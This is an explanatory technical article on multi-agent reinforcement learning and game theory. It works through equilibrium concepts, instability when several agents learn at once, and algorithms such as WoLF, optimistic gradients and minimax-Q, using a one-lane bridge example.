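# Combining game theory with multi-agent reinforcement learning to coordinate many agents in a shared space

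## Basic concepts: games and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each improves its behaviour by trial and error. An agent is anything that observes, acts and receives rewards, such as a simulated car, a warehouse robot or a trading program. Game theory, an older and more mathematical subject, studies situations where the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. Combining the two is attractive because game theory has precise definitions of a stable outcome among several decision-makers, and reinforcement learning has procedures by which agents improve without being told how their environment works. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), a textbook on the combination, lists warehouse robots, autonomous driving, electronic trading and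 competitive games among the applications.

### Two vehicles at a one-lane bridge

Two vehicles arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. Each can Go or Wait and must choose before seeing what the other does. If both go, they crash, and each gets a payoff of −10. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets 3 and the one that waits gets 1, because it still crosses, but later. If both wait, neither crosses and each gets 0.

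| | Vehicle B goes | Vehicle B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Vehicle A waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

(A's payoff comes first in each cell.) Game theorists call such a table a normal-form game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every joint action, which is the list of actions that all agents take at one moment. This pattern of payoffs is called "chicken". It is a general-sum game. The agents' interests partly agree, because neither wants a crash, and partly conflict, because each would rather be the one that goes. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and in a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward.

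An agent's best response is a policy that earns it the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. If B waits, A's best response is to go (earning 3 instead of 0). If B goes, A's best response is to wait (earning 1 instead of −10). A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently played policies in which every agent is playing a best response, so none gains by changing only its own policy. The bridge example has two equilibria without randomness, one where A goes and B waits and one where B goes and A waits.

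There is also an equilibrium in which both vehicles randomise. Suppose B goes with probability p. A's average payoff is then −10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 13p if it goes and p if it waits. These are equal when p = 3/14, about 0.21. If both vehicles go with probability 3/14, each gets the same average payoff from Go and Wait, so neither can do better by changing its strategy.

Both vehicles do badly in this equilibrium. They crash in 9/196 of their meetings, about 4.6%. In about 62% of meetings both wait, and in only a third does exactly one go. Each gets an average payoff of about 0.21, less than the vehicle that always gives way gets in the other two equilibria. Roth (2017), in *Correlated Equilibria*, works through a harsher version in which each driver gets −100 in a crash, a lone driver who goes gets 1, and a driver who stops gets 0. The randomising drivers in that version stop with probability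 100/101, so they rarely crash but also rarely move, and their expected payoff is zero. We can therefore infer little about how well agents are doing from the fact that they reached a Nash equilibrium.

### A traffic light as a correlation device

The two equilibria without randomness avoid all crashes, but in each one the same vehicle always goes first, and the table does not determine which equilibrium occurs. *Correlated Equilibrium*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a traffic light as the natural remedy. It is a fair randomising device that signals one agent to go and the other to wait.

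Suppose a light at the bridge shows green to A and red to B half the time, and the reverse otherwise. Each vehicle can tell from its own signal what the other sees. If the other obeys, a vehicle that sees green earns 3 by going and 0 by waiting, while a vehicle that sees red earns 1 by waiting and −10 by going. Both therefore obey out of self-interest, without enforcement, and each earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average.

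This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions such that, if a signal drew a joint action from it and recommended to each agent its part, no agent would gain by disobeying. Agents that randomise independently cannot reproduce this distribution, because if A and B each go some of the time, sometimes both will go. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the difference in programming terms: in a Nash equilibrium each agent makes its own call to a random number generator, while in a correlated equilibrium all agents share one call.

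The benefit of the shared signal depends on how well the agents could do without it. Suppose both vehicles run the same policy and cannot tell themselves apart. Without the light, they do best if each goes with probability 1/7, which gives each an average payoff of 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with 2 with the light. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove the same kind of limit for a simpler game in which two agents each receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Agents with a shared policy receive at most 0.5 on average in that game.

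The light at this bridge yields the same total of 4 as the two crash-free equilibria, but shares it more fairly. With other payoffs, a signal can also raise the total. In a version from UPC's *Solution concepts* (2026), a set of lecture slides, two drivers who both stop get 4 each, a lone driver who goes gets 5 while the other gets 1, and a crash leaves both with 0. A fair light gives each driver 3 on average. A signal that recommends "both stop" a third of the time, and each of the one-goes outcomes a third of the time, gives each driver 3.33 on average, and drivers still have no reason to disobey. The total of 6.67 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium of that game. However, every agent must be able to read the signal when it acts.

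A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker version, in which no agent gains by committing to one fixed policy before seeing its recommendation. The difference does not appear in the bridge example because, as Garrido-Merchán proves, the two notions coincide in every game with two agents and two actions each. It can appear with three actions, as in a game of rock-paper-scissors where a signal tells both players to make the same randomly chosen move. Every round is then a draw. A player who commits in advance to always playing rock meets rock, paper and scissors equally often and still averages zero, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who waits to hear "rock" knows that the opponent is about to play rock and can win by playing paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium.

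### How one agent learns

Reinforcement learning is for agents that, unlike the vehicles so far, don't know the payoff table. The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a vehicle alone on a road, the state might be its position and speed, and the actions braking, holding speed and accelerating. A reward that arrives t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, so an agent with a small γ gives little weight to later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

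A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s, π) is the discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a three-cell corridor in which a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value of heading right must satisfy V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.976. From the left-hand cell, the value is about 0.857. Almost every method in the field is based on defining values through other values in this way.

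An agent that knew P and R could solve these equations directly. Q-learning is a way to do without that knowledge. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what it will earn by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, having received reward r and landed in state s′, it makes the update that Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as

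Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent has just observed and its previous estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q but occasionally tries a random one to avoid missing better options. If it keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks slowly enough, the estimates converge to the true values.

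Policy-gradient methods skip the table of estimates as the thing to act on and adjust the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and the agent moves them in the direction that raises its expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a) ]

The agent makes an action more likely in proportion to how well that action turns out. Practical versions usually subtract an average return first, so that only actions that do better than average become more likely.

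Both methods work at the bridge provided that the other vehicle has stopped learning. Suppose B goes with a fixed probability q at every meeting. A Q-learner in A's place will find that Go is worth 3 − 13q and Wait is worth q. A policy-gradient learner's expected payoff changes by 3 − 14q for each unit of probability that it moves from Wait to Go, so it drifts towards going if q is below 3/14 and towards waiting if q is above. Either way, the learner ends at a best response. Garrido-Merchán proves that this holds in general. When all other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose optimal policy is a best response. This is probably the most useful link between the two fields, but most of the difficulty comes from the condition that the other agents' policies are fixed.

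### Markov games

The model in which all agents can learn at once is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It is a tuple

(N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, γ)

where N is the set of agents, S the set of states, Aᵢ the actions of agent i, P(s′ | s, a) the transition probabilities given the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), Rᵢ(s, a) the reward to agent i, and γ the discount factor. Only two things have changed from the single-agent model: the action is now a list with one entry per agent, and so is the reward.

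Each agent has its own value function, and it depends on everybody's policy. With π = (π₁, …, πₙ) as the joint policy, the lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I* give agent i's value in a recursive form equivalent to

Vᵢ(s, π) = Σₐ π₁(a₁ | s) ⋯ πₙ(aₙ | s) [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′, π) ]

The product of the π terms is the probability of a joint action when each agent draws its action independently. The bracket is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Best response and Nash equilibrium are defined as before, with Vᵢ replacing the payoff table.

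Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* and proved that two-player zero-sum versions have an equilibrium in stationary policies, meaning policies that depend only on the current state. Fink later extended the existence result to general-sum games with many players, according to the short history in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Littman (1994) brought the model to learning researchers in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, thinking that he was generalising the Markov decision process. He corrects this in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, explaining that Shapley's model came four years before the Markov decision process, which is a special case of it. The original paper put off general-sum games, and Littman writes in the retrospective that he came to find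 them so subtle that he doubts whether anyone can meaningfully solve the general case.

The bridge becomes a Markov game when the state records each vehicle's position and speed. At every step each vehicle brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, and the episode ends when both have crossed or they collide. The next episode begins from new positions. A collision gives a reward of −10, and reaching the far side gives 3. The payoff of 1 for waiting no longer has to be specified separately, because with γ = 0.9 the reward of 3 for crossing ten steps later has a discounted value of about 1.05.

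A vehicle can also commit itself by approaching fast, which makes waiting the other's best response. If one vehicle is nearer the bridge, both can see that, so they can use the rule "the nearer one goes first" instead of a traffic light. Such a rule is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, like driving on the right. "The further one goes first" might also work, but it would be less convenient.

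The extra detail does not remove the original ambiguity. *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021) analyzes two vehicles that meet head-on in a grid two cells wide. In one equilibrium, a particular vehicle gives way. This equilibrium is subgame-perfect, meaning that neither vehicle gains by departing from its plan at any position, including positions the plans would never reach. By symmetry, swapping the vehicles' roles gives another equilibrium. Fu and colleagues also use a grid-world bridge as a many-step version of their game about choosing different actions.

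The

 framework so far makes the simplifying assumption that every agent sees the whole state. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) describes an extension in which each agent has only its own partial observation, like a driver who cannot see around a bend. Each agent's policy must then depend on what it has observed, and even the combined observations of all the agents may not be enough to work out the state.

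### Regret, exploitability and self-play

An agent that doesn't know the game can still measure its mistakes by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Suppose A waits at ten meetings in a row, and B goes at two of them and waits at eight. A has earned 2. Going every time would have earned 2 × (−10) + 8 × 3 = 4, so A's regret is 2. This calculation may overstate what A would have earned by always going, because it holds B's behaviour fixed, and B might have reacted to a rival that always goes.

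Garrido-Merchán explains that if every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Swap regret is a stricter measure that compares an agent's play with rules such as "whenever I was about to play rock, play paper instead". If every agent's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Neither result guarantees a Nash equilibrium in general. The two measures differ under the rock-paper-scissors signal, where both players have zero ordinary regret, but a player who followed that one rule and otherwise played as before would gain an average of a third of a point per round.

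Exploitability measures the distance from a Nash equilibrium. It is the total amount agents could gain if each switched to a best response while the others kept their policies fixed, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. At the bridge, if both vehicles always wait, each could gain 3 by going, for a total of 6. If both toss a fair coin, each averages −1.5 but could get 0.5 by always waiting, a gain of 2 each and 4 in total. In a large game, researchers can't read these gains from a table, so they train a new agent against the frozen policies and measure how much it gains. This agent may fail to find a weakness that exists.

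Littman ran an early version of this test, and it remains a good warning about self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. He trained two identical Q-learners against each other for a million steps in a simplified football game on a four-by-five grid. A resulting policy won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The policy won none of the 1,200 games they completed. Ordinary Q-learning finds deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Littman trained a second pair with an algorithm that plans for the worst-case opponent and can randomise. One of the resulting policies won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger, compared with the 50% that an optimal policy would win.

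Critics asked why Littman froze the policies, since an agent that kept learning could repair a weakness as soon as an opponent found it. In the retrospective, he accepts that separating learning from testing is somewhat artificial, but thinks it reasonable to want a finished policy that holds up without further learning. The result matters for interpreting any self-play score, because the score depends on both policies. Evaluating one of them requires pairing it with a different policy, either an opponent trained to beat it or, where the agents are supposed to cooperate, a partner it did not train with. Researchers call the second test cross-play.

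### What each field lacks alone

A game theorist analysing the bridge starts from the payoff table. On a real road that table is not given, because the payoffs depend on braking distances, sight lines and the other driver's hurry, and there are millions of possible states. Even a complete table may not help much, since no known method finds Nash equilibria efficiently in general. Even when an equilibrium is known, the agents still need a way to reach it.

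The convergence guarantees of single-agent learning depend on transition probabilities and rewards staying fixed. Littman calls this outlook "solipsistic" because other agents can enter only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. If B shifts from going 10% of the time to going 30% of the time, A's best action changes from Go to Wait, and what A learned before the shift favours the wrong action. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that a Markov game has no single optimal policy, since each agent's best response depends on the other agents' policies.

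*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats five requirements for a satisfactory combination of game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which Shoham and colleagues listed in 2007. Agents that learn together should converge on stable strategies; an agent facing fixed opponents should learn a best response; the group should reach an equilibrium; no agent should do worse than its guaranteed equilibrium payoff; and the outcome should be good for the group as a whole. No existing algorithm meets all five in general games.

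Three problems account for much of the difficulty:

- **Non-stationarity** is the change in an agent's apparent environment that comes from other agents' learning, and it can send learners round in cycles.
- **Equilibrium selection** is the question of which of several equilibria the agents end up playing, and at the bridge two vehicles that each learned to go first, with different partners, will crash when they meet.
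- **Scalability** is the problem of growth in the number of agents: with three actions each, two vehicles have 9 joint actions and ten vehicles have 59,049.

This exponential growth is common but not universal. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* gives the counterexample of a system with 1,000 control variables that designers divide among some number of agents. The number of joint actions is the same however many agents there are, but dividing the variables means the agents have to coordinate.

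## Why learning is unstable when every agent adapts

An agent whose co-players have stopped learning faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and can learn a best response to them. Writing that process out makes it clear what changes when the co-players learn too. Let π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) be the probability that the agents other than i take the actions a₋ᵢ in state s. Averaging over those actions gives agent i these rewards and transition probabilities:

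R̃ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̃ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over a₋ᵢ. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call the result agent i's induced Markov decision process. The underlying Rᵢ and P never change, but R̃ᵢ and P̃ᵢ change whenever another agent updates its policy.

When B starts going in 30% of meetings at the one-lane bridge instead of 10%, A's average value for going falls from 1.7 to −0.9, and its average value for waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.3. In the version with positions and speeds, the transition probabilities also change, because the chance that the bridge will be clear a moment later depends on how often B brakes.

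Under independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. This approach is appealing because it needs no communication or central computer. However, each agent's decision problem keeps changing as the others learn.

### Where the single-agent proof breaks

The usual proof that Q-learning converges treats each update as a noisy step towards a target table TQ, where

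(TQ)(s, a) = R̃(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Applying T to two different tables shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. T therefore leaves exactly one table, Q\*, unchanged, and applying T repeatedly brings any starting table closer to Q\*. The noise averages out as the learning rate shrinks.

When the other agents learn, T becomes a different operation at each step, with a different Q\*. Each version of T still shrinks gaps, so every update moves towards its current target, but the updates need not approach one point because the target changes. The error after an update is at most a reduced version of the old error plus the distance the target has moved. This bound goes to zero only if the targets stop moving, which requires the other agents to settle, and their targets depend on this agent.

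The shrinking learning rate that the proof requires also slows each agent's response to change. Suppose A's estimates are plain averages of all the payoffs it has received, and it has tried each action 100 times while B was going 10% of the time. B then switches to 30%. After another 100 tries of each action, A's estimates are about 0.4 for Go and 0.2 for Wait, so it still prefers Go, which now loses an average of 0.9 per meeting. A needs about 134 tries of each action after the switch before it prefers Wait. If it had tried each action 10,000 times before the switch, it would need more than 13,000. With a constant learning rate, old payoffs lose weight faster, but the estimates never stop fluctuating.

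Stored experience becomes outdated in the same way. Many deep reinforcement learning systems keep a memory of past steps (state, action, reward and next state) and train on random samples from it. Old entries remain as useful as new ones for a single agent in an unchanging environment, but when several agents learn, each entry is a sample from the induced problem at the time it was recorded. Training A on a memory drawn equally from the two periods above would train it against a B that goes 20% of the time, although B never behaved that way in either period. Recording every agent's action would make the reward entries valid again, because Rᵢ depends on the joint action and not on anyone's policy. Methods whose critics receive information about all agents during training make use of this.

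### A pursuit that spirals outward

Even without noise or memory, simultaneous learning can move agents away from an equilibrium. Suppose an interceptor and an evader each choose between a northern and a southern route. The interceptor earns 1 if they choose the same route and −1 if they don't, and the evader earns the opposite. The only Nash equilibrium of this game, called matching pennies, is for both to choose each route half the time.

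Let the interceptor go north with probability ½ + a and the evader with probability ½ + b. They meet with probability ½ + 2ab, so the interceptor's expected payoff is 4ab and the evader's is −4ab. The interceptor's payoff rises by 4b per unit of a, and the evader's by −4a per unit of b. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same moment, the new deviations are

a′ = a + 4hb

b′ = b − 4ha

Squaring and adding, the cross terms 8hab and −8hab cancel, which leaves

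a′² + b′² = (1 + 16h²)(a² + b²)

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows at every step unless play starts exactly at the equilibrium. At h = 0.05, it grows by about 2% per step.

Suppose the interceptor starts by going north 60% of the time and the evader 50%. The evader shifts south to avoid the interceptor, and the interceptor follows. After eight steps, the interceptor is back at about 50%, but the evader is down to about 38%, so the interceptor keeps shifting south. A full turn around the equilibrium takes about 32 steps and increases the distance from it by 87%. The distance reaches 0.5 after about 82 steps, and soon afterwards one of the agents is using a single route exclusively. Neither agent makes a mistake by the standards of its own induced problem, because every step raises the payoff it would get if the other agent's probabilities stayed fixed.

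Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. At h = 0.005, a full turn around the equilibrium takes about 314 steps and increases the distance from it by about 6%. If h shrinks on the schedule that single-agent proofs require, the total drift is finite, but play keeps circling more and more slowly without approaching the equilibrium.

*Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) uses the same game and almost the same update, but each player estimates the other's policy from past choices. For two-action zero-sum games whose only equilibrium has both players randomising, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that gradient play with a constant step size eventually reaches the boundary, where at least one player has stopped randomising, and stays there. The drift also occurs with multiplicative weights, a rule that multiplies an action's weight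 by a factor depending on its payoff. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) simulates this rule in matching pennies. Over 3,000 steps, a small square of starting points around the equilibrium expanded and twisted into a shape like a tornado.

*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) proved that when two players, each with two actions, follow the gradient in very small steps, their average payoffs approach those of some Nash equilibrium even if their strategies never settle. The proof assumes that both players know the payoffs and can see each other's probabilities from the previous step, which is more than most learning agents know. A guarantee about average payoffs is also of limited use to a vehicle that has to act on its current policy.

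### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Learning rules other than gradient steps can also fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule in a large class of uncoupled rules always reaches one. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Independent learning is uncoupled almost by definition. The theorem also assumes that agents adjust smoothly and deterministically in continuous time, remember only the current strategies, and return to equilibrium at an exponential rate after small deviations.

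One of their two counterexamples has three players in a ring, each with two actions. Each player earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player, and the only equilibrium is for all three to randomise 50–50. The proof changes player 3's payoffs slightly, which moves only player 1's equilibrium probability. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must adjust player 1's play in the same way in both. Play must stay still at the altered game's equilibrium, so player 1 must also stay still at that point in the original game, where its probability is slightly off 50–50. Player 1 therefore has no tendency of its own to return to 50–50, and by symmetry neither do the others. The growth rates of small disturbances must then add up to zero, but convergence requires all of them to be negative.

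The theorem doesn't explain the interceptor's spiral, because that game is zero-sum. Each agent can infer the other's payoffs from its own, and Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games among the special families where some uncoupled rules converge. They also note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in general. They suggest informally that coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

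Hart and Mas-Colell later relaxed the assumptions on memory and randomness. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* showed that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough for play to reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no agent randomises, with probability one in any game that has one. These are search procedures, and the guarantee that they eventually find an equilibrium puts no limit on how long they take.

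Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, kept the learning rules deterministic but gave agents extra internal variables, which can serve as forecasts of payoffs. For any game with an isolated equilibrium in which everyone randomises over all actions, they show that some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it from nearby. But they also construct pairs of games for which no single rule can learn both equilibria. Some equilibria also require internal variables that are unstable on their own, in which case an agent may fail to learn a best response even when the others stop changing.

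Does the trouble go away if agents know each other's payoffs? Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the uncoupled assumption altogether and still found a game in which no rule works. Their assumptions are of a different kind:

- Today's strategies determine tomorrow's, continuously and without randomness.
- Agents that are at a Nash equilibrium stay there.
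- Convergence means that some single measure of distance falls at every moment outside equilibrium, and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point flowed to the loop in the required way, the space of all strategies would need to have a hole in it, as a thin region around the loop does. The strategy space has no hole, so such a flow is impossible.

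This result is more limited than its title suggests. The game is degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost no games have. In any non-degenerate game, agents can meet the definition with a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves directly toward it. Milionis and colleagues prove this, and point out that someone must first compute the equilibrium. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria for a family of games that is not negligibly small, but that proof needs the further assumption that agents stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

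In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conclude that the real barrier to learning Nash equilibria is probably computational. They conjecture that, unless equilibria are easy to compute, no learning rule whose steps are easy to compute can converge in all games, even if it may take exponentially many steps. They prove this for two families of rules and give a reason to think that standard proof methods won't settle the general case.

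These theorems rule out a guarantee that learning will work in every game. A method may still work in some games, so the theorems do not imply that learning will fail in a particular traffic or robot problem.

### Learning fast when losing

In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) proposed the WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") rule. At each update, an agent compares the expected reward of its current policy with that of its equilibrium policy, given the other agents' current policies. If its current policy has the lower expected reward, the agent changes it by a large step, and otherwise by a small one.

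The interceptor's equilibrium policy always earns zero, so the interceptor is winning when a and b have the same sign and losing when they have opposite signs. Along the spiral, each agent is winning while it moves away from 50–50 and losing while it returns. WoLF therefore slows movement away from equilibrium and speeds up the return. With very small steps and a learning rate twice as high when losing as when winning, the distance from equilibrium falls by about 29% every quarter turn, so a full turn reduces it to a quarter of its starting value.

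Bowling and Veloso proved convergence only when all agents use the rule, and only for a restricted class of repeated games. That class is games with two players and two actions each, according to *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics* (Abdallah and Lesser, 2014). In practice, an agent can't tell whether it is winning without knowing its equilibrium policy, and an agent that already knew that policy would have little left to learn. Bowling and Veloso's practical version substitutes the average of the agent's own past policies. Abdallah and Lesser report that this version fails in the two-action "tricky" game, even though the equilibrium there is also 50–50. A later variant failed in Shapley's game, a three-action relative of rock-paper-scissors. Abdallah and Lesser's own algorithm, which uses only the agent's own rewards, converged in Shapley's game in experiments,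 but they could not prove convergence even for two actions.

### Optimistic updates

Another remedy is for each agent to respond to where the other seems to be heading. Instead of the current gradient, an optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, a guess at what the gradient will be next. For the interceptor and evader this gives

a′ = a + 4h(2b − b_prev)

b′ = b − 4h(2a − a_prev)

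With a step size of h = 0.05, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 2.1% per step after the first few steps, whereas the plain update made it grow by 2%. From a starting distance of 0.1, it takes about 216 steps to reach 0.001. The current policies themselves converge, so agents can stop training and use them. In this game, they converge only if h is below about 0.14.

The extra-gradient method has a similar effect. Both agents take a trial step, compute gradients at the trial point, and apply them from the original point. Here, this shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 1.9% per step, but each step requires two gradient calculations. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists both methods among those proven to converge in zero-sum games.

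The proofs also stop there. In a general-sum game, the other agent may not move in the kind of rotation that a one-step forecast corrects. When gradients are estimated, the difference between two noisy estimates may be mostly noise. In Markov games, a change of policy also alters which states the agents visit later. Yorulmaz and colleagues have an optimistic method for independent learners in general-sum Markov games, but it guarantees only that the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Their bound on the error after T episodes of H steps is proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)), so halving it takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H = 1 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10.

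### Separate time scales and frozen co-players

If learning is unstable because all the agents adapt at once, one could let some adapt much faster than others. Cheruiyot and colleagues state Borkar's standard theorem for two coupled learning processes, in which the slow process's step size shrinks to zero relative to the fast one's. The fast process then behaves as if the slow one were fixed, and the slow one behaves as if the fast one had already finished. They present the theorem for two parts of a single agent, one that estimates values and one that adjusts the policy, but one could try the same idea with two agents.

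Suppose the evader learns so fast that it always plays a best response. If the interceptor goes north slightly more than half the time, the evader always goes south, and the interceptor's next step moves it back towards 50–50 by 2h. The interceptor ends up staying within 2h of its equilibrium policy, and closer as h shrinks. But the evader keeps flipping between always north and always south, so its policy at any given moment is trivial to exploit. Borkar's theorem requires the fast process to have a single stable resting point for every setting of the slow one. This condition fails at the interceptor's 50–50 equilibrium, where every evader policy is a best response. Ten agents would need ten learning speeds, and the slowest would be very slow.

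The extreme version is to freeze co-players in turn. The interceptor trains against a fixed evader until it reaches a best response, then stops learning while the evader trains. Within each round, the learner faces a stationary problem, so the single-agent guarantees apply and stored experience from that round stays valid. But the policies can cycle without converging, even though every round produces a best response. If the evader starts out going north 51% of the time, the interceptor learns to always go north. The evader then learns to go south, the interceptor learns to go south too, and the evader switches to north, after which the same four rounds repeat.

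Learning is somewhat more stable when the agents take turns updating with small steps. If the evader responds to the interceptor's new policy instead of its old one, the quantity a² + b² + 4hab stays exactly constant away from the boundary, and play follows a closed ellipse instead of spiralling out. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies this kind of update in two-player zero-sum games.

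### Where independent learners settle anyway

Matching pennies is a hard case because its only equilibrium requires both agents to randomise. At that equilibrium each agent is indifferent between its actions, so the slightest change in the other's policy can switch its best response. The crash-free equilibria at the bridge tolerate much larger changes. A's best response is to go as long as B goes in fewer than 3/14 of meetings, so B can explore and vary its policy considerably without changing what A should learn. Abdallah and Lesser note that plain gradient ascent provably converges in games with a non-random equilibrium like these, but fails where the only equilibrium is mixed.

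Early experiments are consistent with this. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent Q-learners with joint-action learners, which observe the other agent's actions and keep a value for each combination of actions. They tested both in a game where two agents each received 10 for matching and 0 otherwise. Averaged over 100 trials, both kinds learned to coordinate within about 50 interactions, and the joint-action learners did only slightly better despite having much more information. Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds converge to an equilibrium in repeated games with common payoffs if exploration decreases in the right way.

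Claus and Boutilier were cautious about the practical value of this. In a three-action game, their learners first settled on a combination that was not an equilibrium, then moved in two shifts to an equilibrium worth 7. They missed the best combination, worth 11, because miscoordination around it carried a penalty of 30. Claus and Boutilier also warned that each shift takes longer than the last, because exploration and the learning rate decline over time. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, designed an algorithm to counter a related failure called relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer actions that do tolerably with many partner actions over those that do best with the right one.

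Independent learners have also worked in larger groups. Abdallah and Lesser tested 100 agents on a simulated task-allocation problem in which each agent saw only part of the system. Their algorithm converged faster and achieved a higher average reward than a version of WoLF. Agents learned independently under both algorithms, so the experiment compares update rules but does not show what agents lose by ignoring one another.

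A theorem in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives one reason why learning may be easier in large groups than the impossibility results suggest. No simple adaptive rule reaches a non-random equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule reaches such an equilibrium with probability one in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games. The exceptions may be more common in practice than that fraction suggests, because real situations, such as cars sharing a road, are not drawn at random from all possible games.

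## Algorithms that learn an equilibrium, and their computational limits

An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions. Another family of algorithms stores a value for every joint action, treats the stored values as a payoff table, and solves that game inside each update. In state s, the tables Q₁(s, ·), …, Qₙ(s, ·) form a normal-form game known as the stage game. After the agents take joint action a in state s, receive rewards r₁, …, rₙ and land in s′, each table changes by

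Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ Valᵢ(s′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

This is the single-agent Q-learning update with Valᵢ(s′) in place of the value of the agent's best action in s′. Valᵢ(s′) is agent i's payoff in some solution of the stage game at s′, and the algorithms differ in which solution they use.

### Minimax-Q and Nash-Q

Littman's minimax-Q, which trained the randomising football policies, is for two-player zero-sum games. It uses the most an agent can guarantee itself against any opponent action o:

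Val(s′) = max_π min_o Σₐ π(a) Q(s′, a, o)

A linear program computes this value. If each entry of the table changes by at most δ, the value also changes by at most δ. The single-agent convergence proof uses the same property of the maximum to show that repeated updates shrink errors, so the proof carries over. The agents must still try every joint action in every state repeatedly.

Planning for the worst case is also safe outside zero-sum games, but it is wasteful. At the one-lane bridge, the highest expected payoff that vehicle A can guarantee itself is 3/14 (about 0.21), by going with probability 1/14. If both vehicles plan this way, they both wait in 86% of meetings.

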